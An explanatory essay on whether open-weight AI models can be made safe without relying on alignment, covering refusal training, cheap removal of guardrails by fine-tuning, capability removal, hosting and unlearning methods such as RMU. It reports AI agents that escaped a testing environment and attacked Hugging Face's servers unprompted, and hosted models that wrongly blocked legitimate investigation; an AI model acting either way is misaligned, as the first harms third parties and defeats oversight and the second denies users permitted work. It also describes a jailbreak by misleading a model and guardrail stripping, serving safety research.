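# Can widely distributed AI models be made safe without relying on alignment?

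## What release takes away, and what is being asked

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine the model's output for a given input. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models. A hosted model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, runs on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface without access to the weights. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the rest of the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

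Developers of both hosted and open-weight models rely on alignment, which means training a model to be disposed to act as its developers, its users or society intend. For a hosted model, alignment is one protection among several. Publishing the weights removes most of the others and gives everyone who downloads them the means to undo the alignment. This raises the question of whether the safety of a widely distributed model could rest on something else. The question has become more pressing as open-weight models have gained on the best hosted ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimate in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the gap is now less than a year.

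Keeping all weights private would avoid the problem but lose the benefits of open release. With open weights, outsiders can audit a model, a clinic can run one without sending patient records anywhere, and speakers of a small language can adapt one that no company would adapt for them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

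### How a model learns to refuse

The first and by far the largest stage of building a language model is pretraining. Developers run trillions of word fragments through the network and adjust its weights a little at a time so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and note that most of a model's core knowledge dates from this stage. The model learns virology, chemistry and programming together, and it learns the dangerous parts along with the useful ones because the text contains both.

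Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and to teach the model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. There are two main ways to do refusal training. Developers can write harmful requests paired with the refusals they want, and train the model to imitate these examples. Or they can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model is trained to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly.

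Both methods act on the model's answers, and neither includes a step to remove the virology knowledge from the weights. That omission matters a great deal once the weights are public.

### What the developer can no longer do

The provider of a hosted model may filter both requests and answers. It can also keep records, look for patterns of abuse across many conversations, and close accounts. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

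None of these protections is fully reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, sophisticated attackers get past current safeguards around half the time when they have ten attempts. But a provider that sees an attack succeed can respond the next day.

Releasing a model's weights removes or weakens the safeguards a developer can apply while hosting it. The developer can ship filters with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worthwhile, but anyone running the model can switch them off. The developer also can't monitor conversations or ban accounts. Users can run the model without the labels that mark text or images as machine-made, or train it to stop producing them. The developer can still publish an improved version, but it helps only those downstream who adopt it.

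A developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues found had over three million downloads a month.

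### Aligned with whom?

Alignment and safety are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. Suppose a model is perfectly aligned with its user, meaning it works out what the user wants and does it well. Its safety then depends entirely on what the user wants, and it will help a user who wants to poison a reservoir.

Developers therefore aim at something wider. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of how such training limits the advice that models give, defines alignment as the process by which vendors fine-tune a model towards values such as safety, honesty and harm avoidance. On this definition, the vendor picks the values. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) say the intended audience can range from a single user, through small groups and particular publics, to everyone. A model that suits everyone will sometimes disappoint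 an individual user. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the same tension in terms of control: aligning a model with its developer can reduce the user's control, because the model may refuse the user's instructions.

Refusals also frustrate users who aren't criminals. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models. The models' guardrails wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Some people object to refusals on principle. The developer of a popular program for removing them complained to NPR, in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, of a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable".

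When alignment with the user conflicts with alignment with society, the provider of a hosted model decides which prevails. Once the weights are released, that decision passes to whoever holds them. The holder can train the model to stop refusing with ordinary fine-tuning, which from the holder's point of view simply aligns the model with its new owner. Alignment with society therefore has to withstand changes made by the people it is meant to restrain, while alignment with the user needs no such protection.

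In *Position* (2026), Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues argue against "alignment sufficiency", the view that a fully aligned model would keep its own dangerous abilities in check, so nothing further is necessary. They argue that alignment depends on context. The same question about a virus can be appropriate from a student and inappropriate from someone else, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. They want some abilities ruled out in every context. Open weights raise a more basic objection, since an aligned model can restrain itself only for as long as it stays aligned.

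### Hiding a capability and removing it

A model that refuses to explain how to enhance a pathogen may still have that knowledge. Refusal training suppresses a capability, which means hiding it while it remains in the weights, whereas removal leaves nothing to bring back. Siddiqui and colleagues say that training on human ratings and the various ways of steering a model's internal activity as it runs also suppress capabilities. Leaving dangerous text out of the training data aims to remove them, as do some methods of unlearning, which change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. However, Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that unlearned knowledge can leave traces and re-emerge.

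A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous biology may lack the relevant knowledge or may have it but not show it, and Siddiqui and colleagues complain that current benchmarks often fail to detect the difference. Better evidence comes from having someone with the weights try to restore the capability. If it returns after a little training, the model probably never lost it.

Where removal succeeds, it works however the model behaves and no matter who owns the copy, which alignment does not. A model that never learned how to culture a pathogen cannot teach it. But the model is safe only in that respect. It might still write excellent phishing emails, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

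Removing capabilities is one of three alternatives to relying on alignment. Another is to control access by keeping the weights on a provider's servers, so that many people can use the model without having a copy. The provider can then still use filters, keep records and ban users, but this gives up most of what people value in openness.

The remaining alternative is to defend outside the model, by making the world harder to harm. If a software company has already patched a flaw, an attacker gains nothing from using a model to exploit it. Bengio and colleagues list such resilience as the last layer of defence, after everything developers do to the model and the product around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls resilience critical for open weights in particular, on the grounds that their wide spread is inevitable.

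### Refusal training after release

Refusal training fails so readily once the weights are released partly because a refusal is not a separate component. It consists of small differences in the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge, and more training can shift those numbers again. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay intact beneath it. Someone who wants to remove the wrapper only has to get the model to answer questions again about, for example, the chemistry it already learned in pretraining at the developer's expense.

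Undoing these safeguards takes correspondingly little effort. O'Brien and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning and similar methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training by someone determined to break them. Each step is one round of adjustment to the model's weights.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that fine-tuning could remove almost all of a model's refusals on a budget of under $200, using a single graphics processor. Meta had just released the 70-billion-parameter model, then the most capable open-weight model, after investing heavily in its safety training. Given the same 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the altered version refused five (0.6%). The fine-tuning did not reduce general ability on two standard tests, where the altered model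 scored very slightly higher than the original (0.63 against 0.62, and 0.83 against 0.82).

The experiment measured whether the models would answer, not whether their answers would have helped anyone do serious harm. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of that time had limited scope for misuse. They worried about later models, to which the same cheap method might apply.

By 2026, removing guardrails had become even easier, mainly because it took less skill. Financial Times reporters stripped them from a newer Meta model in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Google, whose models had also been stripped of their guardrails, called the method "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

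Most people who want an altered model can download one instead of making it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, plus 8,164 copies that other people had repackaged, mostly to run on ordinary computers. Makers released about 89 originals a month until an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that. The copies make the supply durable. 10a Labs report that when an account that had published 936 of them disappeared from the site, copies elsewhere survived.

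Other counts differ because they count different things:

- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched more than 700,000 models on the same site and identified 11,598 altered ones, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Multiplied out, that is roughly 179 million downloads, very unevenly spread, since single models in their top ten had millions.
- The author of one tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them. Both figures are his own.
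- For models altered by one popular method, WXXI News gives over 6,000 listings in spring 2026 against about 600 in 2024, and CBS News later found more than 8,000 under a single search phrase.

These figures overlap, so adding them together would double-count. 10a Labs also used a language model to sort the listings, with no human check on its accuracy, and several listings may hold the same weights. A download does not mean that a crime took place. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications built on altered models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious; the rest could have served malicious or legitimate purposes. An earlier survey that 10a Labs cites found that altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so the alteration does not always remove refusals completely. About 41% of the listings were for small models of three to eight billion parameters, which can run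 on a laptop. The counts do show that, for models of this size, refusal training is almost no obstacle to anyone who can search online for an altered version.

### The threats, and a yardstick

The misuse that worries researchers falls under a handful of heads, which call for different skills and different remedies.

- A model could help someone choose, obtain, produce or spread a biological or chemical agent capable of killing many people.
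- A model could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, or carry out much of an intrusion itself.
- Offenders can produce sexual images of children, for which altered open-weight image generators are already the most common AI tools, according to Bengio and colleagues.
- Swindlers can produce phishing messages, cloned voices and fake video cheaply and in quantity.
- Propagandists can flood a public debate with persuasive material that carries no sign of its origin.
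- A lone attacker can get practical advice on explosives or weapons, along with encouragement that no human acquaintance would give.

Tse and colleagues leave AI systems escaping human control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes the problem worse than hosting does. They do include accidents, such as benign fine-tuning that erodes a model's safety training.

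No safeguard on released weights will stop everybody. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any of them, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". Siddiqui and colleagues argue that this aim is not futile, because making harmful changes harder still protects against most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. This leaves open whom the changes should be onerous for, and compared with what.

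Call the recovery cost R. It is the data, computing, skill and time that a given actor would need to give the model back the capability it was meant to lack. Let M be that actor's means, and let E be the cost of getting equally good help elsewhere, whether from a textbook, a hired expert or some other model. The safeguard works against this actor if

R > M or R > E.

The inequality helps organise the evidence, but it can't be used for a calculation because its terms aren't all sums of money, and no budget converts neatly into laboratory experience. It explains why the same safeguard can be excellent against a teenager and worthless against a state. It also shows what was wrong with refusal training on Llama 2-Chat, which could be removed for $200, an amount nearly everyone can afford.

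The comparison with E introduces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. If a safeguard passes only because the same help is easy to get elsewhere, the release adds no marginal risk, but the safeguard has not made anyone safer. E also falls each time somebody publishes a capable model without safeguards, so each release in a series can look harmless compared with the one before. The *Report* warns that these small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one.

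R can fall too, and abruptly. The largest open-weight models still take serious computing and expertise to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues argue that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors for now. But an altered model can be copied like any other file. Once one capable group restores a missing ability and posts the result, R for everyone else drops to what it takes to download the model and find a machine to run it on. A safeguard meant to stop amateurs may therefore have to withstand the most skilled person willing to share an altered model.

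## Four answers and the case for each

In July 2026 the safety of open-weight models became a political issue in Washington. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release prompted an industry letter against restrictions, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign it. Mozilla, which signed the letter, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

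Whether to restrict open weights depends on what else could make them safe. Three answers are to remove the dangerous capability, keep the model hosted, or strengthen outside defences. The fourth is that nothing can replace good judgement in the model itself. Hardly anyone relies on just one of these, and the main disagreement is over which to rely on when the others fail.

### Taking the dangerous capability out

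An aligned model's response depends on the context it is given, and people can lie about that context. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard obtained instructions for bombs and nerve agents from Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, after spending a week misleading it about its circumstances.

Siddiqui and colleagues think some abilities are too dangerous to leave to judgement. They propose "capability control", meaning hard limits on what a model can do, regardless of who is asking or why. Their example is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. A model under such control could not give this guidance to a terrorist or a vaccine researcher. A capability counts as controlled only if nobody can get it out of the model, even by trying hard.

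They sort the methods into three layers:

- Developers can control the training data, so that the model never learns the ability. This works only if they find nearly all the text that gives rise to it, and tracing an ability to particular texts is still an unsolved research problem. If they discover afterwards that they missed some, they have to train the model again.
- They can change the weights of a model that already has the ability, through refusal training, unlearning or training against simulated attackers. Some of these methods can work from an incomplete set of examples, but further training can reverse the change.
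- They can put controls around the running model, such as filters on requests and answers or rules about which tools it may use. Some of these offer firm guarantees, for instance that a model acting on someone's behalf never touches a bank account. Anyone running their own copy can delete them.

Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that no single layer is sufficient and that developers should use all three. Once an open-weight model is released, little of that advice still applies except the choice of training data, which Siddiqui and colleagues call the most robust line of defence for such models.

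Researchers who have tried the approach make a simpler argument for it. Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the University of Oxford (2025) that leaving the knowledge out from the start gave the model "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even under further training. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, makes the same argument. His company has worked with Anthropic on confining chosen kinds of dangerous knowledge to separate modules, which the developer deletes before release. AE Studio (2026) says this gives developers an alternative to either publishing the whole model or withholding it. The source is a press release for the company's own research, but developers do face that choice.

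Removal also doesn't require a provider to watch what people do, so users can keep their data private. Neither hosting nor monitoring offers that combination.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that ordinary users might also benefit from a model without the dangerous knowledge. Safety training tends to make models somewhat worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of this loss comes from training models to withhold abilities rather than to do what people want, and they point to models that refuse harmless requests. If they are right, a model without the dangerous knowledge would need less refusal training and would turn away fewer legitimate users. This remains a conjecture because developers do both kinds of training together, which makes the effects hard to separate.

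Critics doubt that dangerous knowledge can be removed without badly damaging the model. Knowledge of virology may be so interconnected that removing the dangerous part damages the rest, and a capable model might work out the missing part from the harmless facts it still has. Siddiqui and colleagues concede both problems and aim only to make the removed knowledge hard to recover. Even complete removal would do little to prevent fraud, because swindlers need fluent, persuasive writing, and a language model that couldn't produce it would be of little use to anyone.

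### Keeping dangerous models on a server

Removal affects everyone equally, so a vaccine researcher loses as much as a terrorist. A provider that keeps the weights can treat users differently. It can give a university laboratory the full model after checking who works there, give the public a filtered version, and cut off a customer whose requests become alarming. Toby Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access" in 2022. It has a large advantage when knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, because whether a use is good or bad often depends on who is asking.

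Supporters also argue that when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the provider should host it rather than publish its weights, because hosting can be reversed. If the model later proves harmless, the provider can still publish the weights, having lost only some months of openness, but it cannot take back published weights if it discovers a danger.

Hosting can be temporary, and it can allow more or less access. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence so far supports. The company might first offer a model through a monitored interface, then let customers fine-tune versions that stay on its servers, and give early access to defenders it has vetted. A model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish once defences have improved. The company adds that the stages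 have to move quickly, since lessons learned on an old model may not help against a new one.

Thinking Machines Lab's caution is more significant because the company publishes open weights itself. Before releasing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, it ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It doesn't claim that the same would be true of a frontier model.

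In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest a middle course for the most capable systems, in which only verified users could obtain the weights, and only for approved purposes. They compare this to restricted access to medical databases. The comparison is imperfect because one verified user could make the weights available to everyone by leaking them.

Critics have accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which hosts its models rather than releasing their weights, of wanting to ban open-weight models. In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, he writes that the company has never advocated such a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to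 be the ones planning attacks.

His main fear has little to do with open weights. He worries that an authoritarian government, most probably China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment failures come second on his list. Here he thinks open weights potentially riskier than hosted models, because of the controls that developers lose on release. He asks for three measures:

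- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. China's own production is limited, so Amodei expects this to hold back all its models, hosted and open.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which takes far less computing than training from scratch. Amodei says it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's.
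- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. To be effective the testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree because it too has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons.

Critics reply that chip controls mainly encourage China to build up its own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

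Of the three measures, only testing bears directly on whether a particular model's weights should be released. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, or that dangerous models must stay hosted. But a mandatory test would achieve little if developers could still release models that failed it. A hosted model could also pass with the help of filters and monitoring that would be lost if its weights were released. Strict testing would therefore probably keep some models hosted, even without a general ban on open weights.

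Amodei's colleague Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's international chief, has since gone further, telling Bloomberg TV in October that open models carry more risk by definition. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, points out that Amodei's stated position is narrower. Amodei wants testing to settle whether open models are riskier, and testing would be unnecessary if they were riskier by definition.

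### Defending the world outside the model

Hosting doesn't protect against models that other people publish. Z.ai, another Chinese company, has released the weights of GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. It refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks in the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if an American developer filters its own training data or keeps its own weights private, GLM-5.2 will be just as useful to an attacker. Defences outside the model have the advantage of working against any model, regardless of who built it or how carefully.

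Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the underlying idea in the title of a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. The text of a phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary request to confirm a delivery. The sender's intentions and the link at the bottom make it criminal, and the model that wrote the text may have been given neither. An email service can inspect the link and block the message whether a person or a model wrote it.

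Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, applies similar reasoning to open weights. It had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. News reports gave an early count of more than 70 companies. By 3 August Microsoft, which also published the letter, listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier AI laboratory that declined to sign.

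The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Hugging Face had just run into this problem when hosted models refused to help it investigate a break-in. The signatories also expect a broad community of researchers to find flaws in open models and develop safeguards for them, as programmers do with open-source software.

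The signatories deny that hosting by itself makes a model safe. Hosted models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if society depends on a handful of them, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories want protections based on demonstrated harms rather than on an assumption that closed systems are safer.

The argument about defenders is stronger than the comparison with open-source software. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used program, its maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be protected. When a safer version of a model is released, an attacker has good reason to keep using the old one. Researchers can learn from open inspection how to build the next model more safely, but they can't repair the copies that attackers keep.

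The letter is also more a defence of openness than a plan for managing its risks. The signatories ask policymakers to provide computing power for startups, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They don't ask for faster patching of software or tighter control over dangerous biological materials. Özcan and colleagues are more specific. They want stronger cybersecurity standards for power grids and nuclear facilities, and they want DNA manufacturers to screen orders more rigorously. They also want specialist bodies to exchange information with AI safety institutes, citing NATO's cyber defence centre and the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as examples to build on. But they treat this work as one of three parts of their approach, along with better safeguards in the model and common standards for release.

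Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control over their own technology. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that attackers would benefit more, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He regards Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as close to the best case for such a defence.

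Thinking Machines Lab is uncertain even about cybersecurity, where a capable model could help defenders find and patch flaws first or help attackers exploit many systems that are still unpatched. So the case for outside defence depends on the threat. It is more convincing for phishing, where an email service can block a message in seconds, than for a new virus.

Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Companies that sell access to hosted models gain from scrutiny of their open rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, published on 22 July 2026, reports a warning from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting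 the largest companies. Within days of that article, OpenAI had signed the letter, although The Decoder reports claims that it was still lobbying against open weights. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show which claims are false.

### Why a capable model still needs good judgement

Removal works best for a short list of abilities that almost nobody needs, but most harm doesn't come from those abilities. A nurse and a person in despair may ask the same question about the lethal dose of a common medicine. Deleting the answer would fail the nurse and do little for the other person, who needs a response that recognises the danger and offers help. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab had outside testers examine how the model dealt with users at risk of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Developers can't make a model respond well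 to these users by filtering out what it knows.

The central argument for keeping alignment as part of the solution is that most abilities are dual-use. A useful model will always have some abilities that people can use to cause harm, so someone or something has to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. The provider can do part of this for a hosted model, but when a user runs an open-weight model on a laptop, only the model itself is left to do it.

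Siddiqui and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this view, although they argue against relying on it. If the same knowledge of virology is useful for both vaccines and weapons, and a model might piece together what its developer left out, then removing the worst capabilities still leaves many cases where safety depends on the model's judgement. The developer would therefore still have to align the model.

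Someone who holds a model's weights and wants to strip out its alignment can do so, but someone who downloads the model to answer customers' letters doesn't want to. For that person, the model's dispositions keep working as its developer left them. They protect against accidents, careless instructions and bad advice, which removal and access control largely miss.

Dispositions matter more when a model acts as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out of a testing environment, according to Axios, and OpenAI had not instructed them to attack. Such attacks take skills close to those a programmer uses to find and fix bugs. Because those skills would be hard to remove from a model meant for software work, developers have to try to ensure that the model doesn't use them to attack.

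Some researchers go further and argue that removing undesirable material from the training data can make alignment harder. As Siddiqui and colleagues summarise their work, Li and colleagues (2025) hold that a model trained without such material forms a less developed internal representation of what it should avoid, which can weaken later control. Someone learning to avoid poisonous mushrooms likewise does better after seeing a few. Maini and colleagues (2025) favour adding to such material or reworking it, so that later stages of training have more to build on, and claim that this often works better than filtering alone. They dispute whether deletion is the best way to control the training data, not whether to control it, and Siddiqui and colleagues also cite them in support of such control.

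If a clear internal representation of something harmful makes it easier for a developer to steer an open-weight model away from it, the same representation may make it easier for someone else to steer the model back. How much that matters depends on what the model has learned. Li and colleagues worked with toxic language, where the concern is a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way. Recognising abuse takes only common knowledge, but a model that recognises a working protocol for a pathogen may have learned the protocol. It could therefore be right to train a model on plenty of insults and no pathogen protocols, and both camps could accept that without conceding much.

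Siddiqui and colleagues want hard limits as a backstop for when alignment fails, and the strongest argument for alignment is compatible with having one.

### The facts on which they part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much control a private company should have over what other people may ask. More of it is about questions of fact, and answering them would strengthen some of the four positions and weaken others.

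One question is whether removing knowledge from a model lasts. If someone can recover the knowledge for a few hundred dollars, removal is little better than refusal training. If recovery takes a skilled team, expensive computing and data that are hard to obtain, removal gives open-weight models a protection that nothing else in the file can provide. The answer may differ between knowledge that a developer erased after training and knowledge that the model never acquired.

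Removal also depends on whether dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones. Thinking Machines Lab is interested in reducing capabilities "that depend on specialized knowledge", but calls even this an active research question. The steps for enhancing a virus may be specialised enough to leave out, but finding a flaw in a program may take the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. If so, removal could help a lot against biological weapons but very little against cyberattacks or fraud.

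Hosting works only as long as access control holds. Thieves may steal the weights, users may get past the filters, and a rival may publish an equally capable model. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by a little over four months. If that lag persists, hosting a model delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the time.

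The case for hosting therefore depends partly on whether outside defences can be ready soon enough and whether they will be sufficient. Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree most directly on this point. If research showed that defenders usually gain more than attackers from a new model, that would favour early release. If it showed that defenders gain more than attackers in software but less in biology, that would favour publishing models with strong software skills and no knowledge of biology, provided that developers can build them.

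The role left for alignment depends on the answers to all of these questions. If removing knowledge from a model lasts only for a narrow range of specialised topics, the model can still help with many harmful uses, and its dispositions are the only protection that comes with the download. It then matters how much protection those dispositions provide when users don't want to remove them, and whether any can survive attempts by users who do.

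## Whether a capability can be erased after training

Developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training it. They could then filter the dangerous text out of the training data and retrain from scratch, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call this impractical for such large datasets. Unlearning is meant to achieve much the same result by modifying the finished model, at a fraction of the cost.

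*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) recounts that interest in unlearning began with privacy rules and that most early methods erased particular records or facts. Dangerous knowledge is harder to erase because it covers whole fields, and nobody has a list of every training sentence it came from. A method given a sample of virology papers must also erase virology knowledge that the sample doesn't cover.

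### A set to forget and a set to keep

An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set is a sample of what the model should lose, and the retain set is a sample of what it should keep. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high if the model still handles the forget set well or has become worse at the retain set.

The simplest methods run ordinary training backwards. A method called gradient difference raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while reducing it on the retain set:

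L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the prediction errors on the two sets, and α is the weight the developer puts on retention. Raising α does less damage to the model but leaves more of the unwanted knowledge in place.

Li and colleagues' own method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token, meaning a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. These lists are the model's hidden states. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, the hidden states become useless when the text concerns a dangerous subject and stay as they were otherwise:

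L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The terms mean the following:

- M_new(t) is the hidden state for token t in the model that the developer is changing, and M_old(t) is the hidden state for the same token in a frozen copy of the original.
- The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, so each part of the loss grows as the new hidden state moves away from its target.
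- The vector u is a random direction of length one, which the developer draws once and then keeps. The number c sets how far along that direction the hidden states should go.
- As before, α weighs keeping against forgetting. Li and colleagues used values from 350 to 1,600, depending on the model.

The direction u is arbitrary. An earlier version of the method steered the model towards the hidden states of a novice, until Li and colleagues noticed that the direction made no difference. The method works by making the hidden states very large, because later layers cannot process such large values well. The procedure changes only three layers and takes a few hundred updates.

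### Testing for dangerous knowledge without publishing it

To test whether unlearning has worked, researchers need questions about the dangerous knowledge, but a thorough public exam on bioweapons would help people build them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) therefore tests proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but closely related to what an attacker would need. Specialists wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity at a cost of more than $200,000.

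Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had withheld from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the proxy tracks the sensitive knowledge, though it comes from a single small model. The benchmark also tests only knowledge, so a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan.

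RMU did well by this measure. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. Guessing would score 25% on either test. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi-34B dropped from 75.3% to 30.7% in biology and lost two points in general knowledge. Older methods did much worse. One lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5%, yet ruined its ability to hold a conversation.

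RMU did more damage to knowledge closely related to its target. It removed introductory virology and computer security along with the dangerous material. When Li and colleagues tried the method on law, the model's score in jurisprudence, which they had wanted to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They didn't attempt to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the gain in safety would outweigh the drawbacks.

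RMU also resisted attacks through the prompt. An automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards got the original Yi-34B to answer a dangerous question in fewer than 50 steps. The same search got only gibberish from the version treated with RMU, even after 2,500 steps, which took seven hours on a powerful processor.

Li and colleagues designed the unlearning method RMU for hosted models. In an appendix, they tested the open-weight case by fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set. The model's score recovered, and they concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open models.

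### Gone or only hidden

When someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on dangerous text and then gets dangerous answers, the fine-tuning may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model that knowledge from scratch. The difference affects how hard the capability is to recover. An attacker who has a small part of the knowledge can get the rest from the model if it is still in the weights. If it is gone, the attacker has to supply all of it, and someone who already has all of it needs the model much less.

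Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all of these facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and then asked it about the remaining fifth. Fine-tuning on the year of one event can't teach a model the year of another, so if the model recovers the missing answers, they must have been in the weights all along.

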